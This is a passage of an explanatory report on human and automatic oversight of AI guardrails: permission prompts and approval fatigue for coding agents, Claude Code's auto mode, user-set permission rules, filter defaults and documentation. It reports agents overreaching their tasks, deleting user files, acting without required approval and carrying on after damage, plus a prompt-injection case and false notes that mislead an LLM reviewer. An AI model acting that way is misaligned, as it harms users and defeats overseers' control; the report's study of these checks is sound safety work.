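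People may also ignore the uncertainty display, especially when they are in a hurry, though the evidence for this is less direct. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, but they measured the influence of the estimate itself, not attention to a confidence figure. A reviewer with 200 messages to clear may well read the word "unsafe" and skip the number next to it.

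### Reviewing single cases and setting policy

Developers make different kinds of decisions depending on how much freedom they give the AI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for coding agents. At the fourth level, the agent runs commands and a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At the fifth, the person approves only the finished result, and at the sixth, only exceptions and the policies that govern the agent.

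Someone who reviews individual cases can use most of the designs above, but highlights and explanations that let her check a verdict in seconds help her most. Judging a message before seeing the verdict is worth the extra effort for samples of passed messages and for doubtful cases with serious consequences. Doing this for every message would slow her down and might make her reject good verdicts. A verbal hedge is useful only if she has time to investigate and a source to consult.

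The integrator who sets a policy once gets little from hedges or highlights, because her code processes the verdicts and nobody reads them. She needs numerical scores her code can use and the error rates at each possible threshold, measured on her own labelled examples. She can still apply the judge-first principle by having people label those examples before they see the filter's scores. She could also decide how many misses she will accept before she looks at the test results, so that they don't influence her standard.

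Some integrators have a second model check the first tool's verdicts, but the second model can also rely too much on the tool. *Trusting the Tool* tested language models that looked for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. When the researchers inserted false notes that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws that some models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models usually looked at the code and found the check.

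Telling the model to be more careful didn't reliably solve the problem, and the most promising instruction failed on new examples. Having the model verify each note in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had proved false, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions with false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, while a second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. An integrator who uses a second model to review passed messages should therefore have it check the reason for each pass separately before she relies on a prompt telling it to be sceptical. She should also test whether the separate check helps with her own model.

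## What happens when developers must approve an agent's actions one by one?

With permission prompts, the developer decides whether each of the agent's actions goes ahead. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They point out that a single request, such as reorganising an app's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts.

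People approve nearly all of an agent's actions, and most of the evidence suggests that they usually don't stop the few dangerous ones. This is partly because they get tired, but also because the approval prompts tend to cover steps too small to judge and to leave out what each step will do.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving the command had no effect, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then compared the testers with its automatic reviewer on the same commands.

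The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them stopped, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so a person who answers prompts the way these testers did would add about half a percentage point to the reviewer's result.

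The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 (13.6%). Chance would rarely produce such a large gap if every tester had seen a different command, so the testers and the reviewer probably had trouble with some of the same commands. This is the overlap that Ghanem's formula describes. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 116 could be copies of one or two that looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

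The low refusal rate matters more than the overlap in the two checks' mistakes. Even if those mistakes had been unrelated, the checks would have stopped only about 953 commands, or 90.5%.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that automatic review would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a wrong approval. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how people or the automatic reviewer would handle an action that is harmful only in context, such as deleting a folder that another team still needs. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

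It is also slightly unclear whether the testers were developers. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026) calls them developers. Willison accepted that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

### How much fatigue explains

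The tester study shows signs of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer did equally well early and late in a session.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

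Fatigue during the session also explains few of the misses. If the testers had refused commands at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved about 874. Many testers may have already developed a habit of approving commands in their own work, which this study couldn't measure.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. After *ℓ* requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

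$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a *C* of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions after 50, and catches 20% from the 65th request onwards. Turan applied this to a set of 125 coding-agent actions. When the reviewer had to judge all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system asked about only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, because routine requests no longer used up the reviewer's attention.

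No people took part in the simulation, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The assumed catch rate looks generous compared with Anthropic's figures, since Turan's simulated reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions even when exhausted, while Anthropic's testers caught 17% when they were fresh.

Cutting the number of prompts helps, but not enough if developers refuse few dangerous commands even at the start. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, one of them dangerous, and the developer's refusal rate for dangerous commands falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays there. If she sees all 200 actions, she has a 6–7% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If a filter shows her only ten, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, her chance rises to about 14%. She might do better in practice, because she would have more time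 for each prompt and more reason to expect danger.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the company's figure from August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users' settings are better evidence that many of them want the prompts to stop. By Anthropic's count, 62% had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

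### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 on the 0-to-10 harm scale meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review.

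This comparison is much weaker than the tester study because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones. The same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with automatic review. Anthropic didn't publish what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so either mode could have the higher overall rate of harm.

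The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Automatic review wasn't yet the default, so the people using it may have had different skills from those approving actions manually, or given their agents different work. Some commands in the manual sessions may have run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had created rules that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking. A Python program can do almost anything a shell command can, so such a rule removes most of the protection.

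### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts editing. The same people seem to judge a whole task much more strictly.

Part of the gap comes from "refuse" meaning different things for plans and commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option for turning down a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change, so many of the 39% are probably requests for revision. Turning down a plan disrupts little, since the agent hasn't edited anything yet, while refusing a command interrupts work under way. Plans may also need correcting more often than commands, in which case a higher refusal rate would be right even if people read both equally carefully.

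Whether developers approve a whole plan or individual commands probably matters too. A developer can compare a plan with what she asked for, but a single command often makes sense only as one step in a sequence she hasn't been following.

Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This may be because such commands are rarer, but the answers suggest that developers mostly check whether the agent is doing the right job.

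None of this shows that people would notice danger in a plan. An experiment could test that by putting the same harmful step into a plan for some developers and into a prompt to approve a command for others. A plan also leaves out details that can matter. "Remove the old test files" may be a sensible step, but reviewing the plan won't protect a developer whose agent later picks the wrong folder.

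### Rules that users set in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts by letting users decide once what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

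One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
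|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than the people who approved every action, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and automatic review was no longer significant after that correction. Standing rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

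People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide at a prompt. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 went ahead under "allow" rules. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked every overreach involving private information without stopping any required action, though people couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

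Yan couldn't tell why this group approved so much. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The group may also have approved more because people who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the 40% includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

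Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is easy to see as helpful. Their earlier answers are a better guide to which approvals were mistakes. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked participants how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said the assistant should never take.

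In the automatic-review group, the reviewer flagged all 7 cases of overreach, but people then approved 46% of them. A developer may also lose much of the benefit of her agent's reviewer if she sets it to request her approval for risky actions instead of blocking them. Yan's participants weren't developers and had no real money or data at risk, so her loss could be much larger or smaller.

People in all three groups felt about equally in control, although their protection differed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found a similar mismatch when they tried five commercial agents. The agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". A user who relied on that setting would have believed she was checking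 actions she never saw.

### What a prompt shows

Developers can judge a command only if they know what it will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt did appear, but it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

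In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which stands for the user's home directory on the command line, and deleted the whole directory instead. Where the reports made clear whether users could recover, the harm was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases. People are more likely to report serious damage, so these shares don't measure how often agents cause it.

The approval options can be as hard to judge as the command itself. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex approval prompt for a script that replaced one word in one file. One option was to approve the script and stop future prompts for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A developer who chose that option to dismiss one prompt would also approve later edits to other files.

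Reading an agent's code carefully doesn't make up for approving its actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%). Those who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, reported that they less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Diffs may give developers something concrete to check, but cautious developers may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions.

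In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the approval prompt contains more information. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

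Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four types of prompt, each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them malicious. The simplest prompt briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of the consequence, for example that an attachment taken from the full invoice rows would now go to the auditor.

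| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, although people decided faster with the consequence statement than with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either the statement or the log.

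Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had nothing else to do, made only 12 decisions, and saw a malicious request every other time. A developer busy with her own work has none of these advantages, so the figures in the table are probably too optimistic for her.

The tradeoff would also look different if 1% of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more unsafe requests. But people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend more than four and a half extra hours on the prompts, at 17 extra seconds each. That could be worthwhile for access to a customer database, but hardly for edits to a test file.

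Developers can also over-rely on consequence statements. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account. This is sensible because in most of Zhong and colleagues' reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. But the monitoring software behind the statements recognised only 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong or incomplete, and the mammogram experiments suggest that many wouldn't.

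### Asking about what can't be undone

Some designs ask for approval less often by taking into account whether the user could undo an action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls down a page without asking. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

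Other designs make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's files until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo those changes, and the user reviews the combined changes at the end. Undoing a command can't help once the agent has read a password, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent can access sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed fewer responses from the user.

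Zhong and colleagues also gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes looked like part of the task, and YoloFS held them until the user decided whether to accept them. A user could still approve the changes by mistake, especially in a long list of changed files. But the user would review the actual changes once, after the agent finished, which is closer to judging a plan than to approving dozens of commands one by one.

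Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. If the user pays no attention, the action goes ahead without their approval, so this approach is suitable only where undoing really works. Holding back file changes does not undo an email the agent has already sent or a payment it has made.

Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted similar things. More than half of their answers about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom were requests for firm limits on agents, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. Skipping the approval prompt is also more reasonable when an action can be undone, since losing a file does little damage if the developer can restore it in a minute.

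## What do default settings change?

A default is the setting that applies when a developer chooses nothing. In experiments, people are usually much more likely to end up with an option if it is the default, although the size of the effect varies widely. Guardrail defaults can determine whether a filter runs, how strict it is, and whether a person or a model reviews a coding agent's actions. Google leaves the adjustable filters for its current Gemini models off by default, while Azure's are on by default, according to Microsoft's 2025 documentation. Anthropic began moving Claude Code users from permission prompts to automatic review in August 2026.

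### Why people keep a default

An integrator may keep a default to save effort, since changing it means finding the setting, learning what its levels mean and testing the alternatives. She may also take it as a recommendation from a vendor who knows the filter better than she does. Or she may not realise she has a choice. A request to Gemini that omits the safety settings works normally, and nothing in her code shows that the filters are off.

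Programming libraries can also hide choices. A Java programmer who asks the standard library for AES encryption without naming a mode usually gets ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so can reveal patterns in the data. A colleague who reads the code later sees "AES" but no mention of a mode. A programmer who doesn't know the setting exists has no reason to revisit it, unlike one who kept the default to save effort and can return to it later.

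*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out choice, where people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out version raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average. With an effect of that size, a filter that 40% of integrators would turn on themselves would stay on for about 67% if it were on by default.

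The effects varied widely around the average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two. They worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and better for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

Other researchers doubt that such averages mean much. One meta-analysis of nudges, the wider family of design choices that includes defaults, estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but a reanalysis that corrected for unpublished results estimated it at about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) and the research-methods blog Data Colada both argue that an average over such different interventions is a poor guide to any one of them. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated their own average, but advise caution because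 the results varied so much.

Time pressure may explain some of the variation. In four experiments and a meta-analysis, *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A developer who adds a filter an hour before a product demonstration may therefore be more likely to keep its default than one who has a day for testing, though the extra time helps only if the developer knows the setting exists.

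### Filters that start off

The Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. They cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and attempts to get around the safety filters. Google gives "the model's inherent safety" as the reason, and advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it. Separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on.

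This wording turns the default into a recommendation, and the reason behind it is only partly convincing. When a model refuses harmful requests, there is less need to block its replies. But a refusal is returned as an ordinary reply, so the homework app's integrator gets no flag when a pupil asks how to hurt a classmate. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the same models, also warns that the models can still produce harmful responses, especially when explicitly asked for them.

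On the cloud platform, "off" also means that the integrator receives no ratings, so she can't count how many replies the filter would have blocked, which she would need to know to decide whether to turn it on. Another setting returns the ratings without blocking anything, but Google doesn't offer it to all customers. She could choose the most lenient threshold, which blocks only content rated high and should still return ratings for the rest.

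The default also depends on the model. Google Cloud's instructions for one way of calling the service still list blocking at medium and above as the default, probably a leftover from older models. A developer who read only those instructions would think her filter was on. If she built her app on a model with the old default and never set a threshold, she could lose the filter just by changing the model's name in her code. Writing the threshold into the code, even when it matches the default, would prevent this, as would testing each upgrade with content that should trigger the filter.

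### Filters that start on

Azure, by contrast, filters content by default. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on Azure listed a default medium threshold for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and replies. Integrators could make the filter stricter or limit it to high-severity content themselves, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off completely. The effort of changing the default therefore discouraged them from removing the filter, whereas with Gemini it discourages them from adding one.

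A filter can be on but set at the wrong level for the product. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, which passes at the medium threshold. That could be fine in a forum for adults but not in an app for schoolchildren. An integrator who sees that filtering is on may assume that someone has chosen a suitable level for her product, even though Microsoft doesn't know who will use it.

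Another Azure default let requests through unfiltered when the filter was down or too slow. The response carried the usual success code, and only an error message in one of its fields showed that the check hadn't run. An integrator who never looked at that field would have assumed the reply had been checked.

Microsoft also required approval to label content without blocking it. Both companies thus restricted the setting that would let an integrator see how a filter classifies real traffic before relying on it. Amazon's detect mode for Bedrock lets integrators do this.

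### Who moved to automatic review

Developers first had to switch on auto mode in Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, presented it as a research preview. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and people who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider, kept Manual mode at first so that their administrators could review the change. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan.

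What the August change did to a developer on one of the first plans depended on her existing settings:

| Before the change | New sessions after the change |
|---|---|
| No starting mode in any settings file | Auto mode, with a notice the first time |
| No starting mode, but broad rules allowing shell commands | Auto mode, which ignores those rules |
| A different starting mode in the user's own settings | The same mode, with one question about switching |
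| Bypass mode, chosen with a command-line option | Bypass mode |
| A starting mode from the Team administrator | The same mode |

Before August, Manual mode was Claude Code's default, so a developer who wanted to approve every action had no reason to specify it in a settings file. Her settings looked the same as those of a developer who had never considered the question, and Claude Code switched both to the new default. In the terminal, a notice of the change appeared once, at the top of a session. According to Anthropic's September documentation, the first session after upgrading to a version with the new default still started in Manual mode, so a developer who checked right after upgrading could have concluded that nothing had changed.

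Many users had already given up much of the protection that prompts offer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode does not apply such rules, so the new default added a check to commands these developers had been running without one.

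The new default didn't affect the quarter of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, because users have to choose that mode and the default doesn't override their choice. Anthropic had written in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who bypassed permissions, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. The change therefore automatically switched some of the careful developers, who had the most to lose, while those who stood to gain the most had to switch themselves. Some of the bypassed sessions may have been harmless, since Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated containers and virtual machines.

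### When the user gets control back

Claude Code returns to permission prompts after the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Users can't change these limits, and approving the prompted action restarts automatic review. Only blocks count toward the limits, so control doesn't return to the user when the reviewer wrongly allows harmful actions, however often this happens.

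A developer who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes herself therefore has to take a deliberate step. She can press Shift+Tab to return to Manual mode, or write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, such as those that push code, while auto mode handles the rest. She can also tell Claude "don't push", and the reviewer will block matching actions. But that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action when she needs a guarantee.

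Some users already make exceptions to auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions by hand. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so the examples show what experienced users can do but aren't evidence of how most people use the tool.

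### The case for the change and the doubts

Anthropic's argument is based on evidence that users approve nearly every prompt and that paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic reviewer did. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, accepts much of this argument. Vonk had already chosen to switch to auto mode, and describes many users turning off a safety measure because it got in their way. If users disable a strict check, a moderately good one that they leave on can protect them better.

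The default also determines how cautious the reviewer is. In Anthropic's March tests, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. A slower second stage re-examined the blocked actions, which reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice that, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Even so, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, and developers who keep the default accept the same trade-off, whether or not it suits their work.

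Vonk's main reservation is that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, similarly says that teams' oversight may have loosened without anyone approving the change, but gives no figures on how many teams overlooked it. Oversight could also have loosened only for teams that were reading their prompts. Teams with broad allow-rules got a stricter check than before.

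Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests, when the download is a program that steals data. The instruction looks like a normal part of the work, so he doubts that any reviewer could reliably stop it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* (2026), by Convective, a consultancy that sells AI services, likewise argues that the reviewer is a filter and can't replace a sandbox.

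### Checking the work afterwards

Auto mode also leaves more checking until after the agent has acted. Claude Code allows most edits to files inside the project without sending them to the automatic reviewer, because developers can inspect them later in version control. Without Manual mode's prompts, reading the changes afterwards may be a developer's only chance to catch a bad edit.

Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on how often developers read these changes, or whether that has changed since the switch. Its evidence is about dangerous actions, which the reviewer is supposed to stop before they happen. Developers who no longer have to answer prompts might have more attention for the finished code. But they might also read it less carefully because they believe it has already been checked, even though the reviewer never looked at most of the edits.

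Developers seem to have more work to check. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review. If total review time stayed the same, each pull request would get a fifth less time. The comparison may exaggerate auto mode's effect, since more productive developers may have adopted it sooner. But an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once, and that one overnight run left him three pull requests to review in the morning.

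Claude Code's interface could also lead users to focus later checks on blocked actions rather than on those that were wrongly allowed. It lists recently blocked actions in a separate tab, where users can retry them. This helps them find false alarms, but to find a miss they have to search through everything the agent did.

Anthropic moved Enterprise customers to the new default some weeks after the first group, so it could measure how the default affected later checking. For those weeks, it could compare the two groups' changes in time spent reading code and in the number of faults found before release. Each group's change should be measured from its own earlier level, because Enterprise teams may have stricter review rules to begin with.

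## Does documentation change what developers do?

Documentation changes what developers do mainly through the code they can copy from it. In experiments, programmers reused insecure examples, sometimes knowingly. When a warning appeared as they ran their own code, most fixed the problem. The evidence that written caveats help is much weaker. The experiments covered encryption and app security, and none tested documentation for a guardrail.

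### OpenAI's guide and information sheet

The homework app's integrator would probably start with OpenAI's moderation guide. In it, OpenAI advises developers to use the overall flag for a first decision and then look at the categories and scores. It describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer could reasonably think this caveat covers only the scores, and let the flag block messages by itself.

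The code samples make that reading more likely. The guide has samples in four programming languages for requests that return a reply and its moderation results together. The JavaScript, Python and Java samples print only the input and output flags, while the Ruby sample prints the full results. None of them blocks anything, so they don't contradict the caveat. But a developer in a hurry only has to replace the line that prints the flag with one that blocks the message, and none of these samples shows how to send a doubtful message to a person.

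The samples handle failed checks better. The three that print only the flag also stop with an error if moderation didn't run, so a developer who copies them won't mistake a failure for a pass. The Ruby sample has no such safeguard.

OpenAI's examples show why developers may need to review flags. The prompt in the samples asks the model to refuse a request for weapon instructions, but according to the guide, a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A developer who runs the sample may therefore see a good reply flagged. In another example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, though the image could be unsuitable for small children but fine in a history lesson.

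The integrator has to get accuracy figures from the information sheet that OpenAI published in June 2026. It gives one number per category, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for the predictive value of a flag. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, from catching almost no violations to catching all of them. A perfect filter would score 1. OpenAI's filter scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

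These figures suggest that the integrator should test threats and self-harm instructions first. They don't prove that the filter is worse at those categories, because the area also depends on how common each kind of content is in the test data. A filter that ranked messages at random would score about 0.5 if half of them were harmful and 0.05 if one in twenty were. The sheet doesn't say how common each category was.

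She also can't work out how often a flag in her app will be right, because OpenAI doesn't say which point on its precision-recall curve corresponds to the flag. A curve with an area of 0.637 could include one threshold at which a filter catches 30% of threats and 85% of its flags are correct, and another at which it catches 80% and 45% are correct. If threats are rarer among her pupils' messages than in the test data, the share of correct flags will be lower.

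OpenAI ran the tests only on text when it released the model in September 2024, so the sheet has no results for images, although six of the 13 categories work on them. The sheet reports better accuracy than the previous model across forty languages but gives no figure for any language. It also names four other datasets on which OpenAI compared the filter with a competitor, but doesn't give the results. The guide's samples request the latest version of the model, which OpenAI plans to keep upgrading, so the 2024 figures may not apply to the version a new app uses.

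The sheet does link to public test data. The integrator could run the filter on that data and count the flag's errors herself, but she still wouldn't know how the filter handles schoolchildren's messages.

Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how developers cope without error rates. In *Moderation scores and flags*, the developer of a text editor says they automatically suspended accounts after three flags. Harmless requests kept triggering the rule, so the developer switched to flagging any score above 0.5, but a request to describe a Second World War battle scored 0.6 for violence. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, another developer asks whether to allow an image that OpenAI flagged at a violence score of 0.35. A reply points out that OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds. Both developers had noticed false alarms, but neither mentions checking for harmful content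 that went unflagged. Two posts aren't enough to tell how common this is, and the first may be older than the guide's caveat.

### Copied code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published as *You Get Where You're Looking for*, in which 54 people, mostly students, wrote parts of an Android app. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, such as storing a user's password on the phone. Each task could be solved securely or insecurely, and the introduction didn't mention security. One group could use only Android's official documentation, and another only Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. A third could use only two books, and the fourth could use anything.

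| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |

People with the official documentation wrote as many secure working solutions as those with Stack Overflow, and the groups were about the same size. The Stack Overflow group also wrote 17 insecure ones that worked, while people with the official documentation often had no working solution. Many of them could explain the secure approach but couldn't implement it.

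People who could use any source opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow. But as their time ran out, they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow, and their results resembled those of the Stack Overflow group.

Participants sometimes copied code even when they knew it had a problem. One said of a snippet, "I know this is a very bad idea", and used it anyway. Another said that a real app shouldn't do this, so some participants may have been less careful because the app wasn't real. Others may never have seen a warning. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow threads that contained working code, ten had only insecure code, and just three of those ten discussed the security implications.

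Copied code also ends up in real products. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack overflow considered harmful?*, analysed 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of these apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet.

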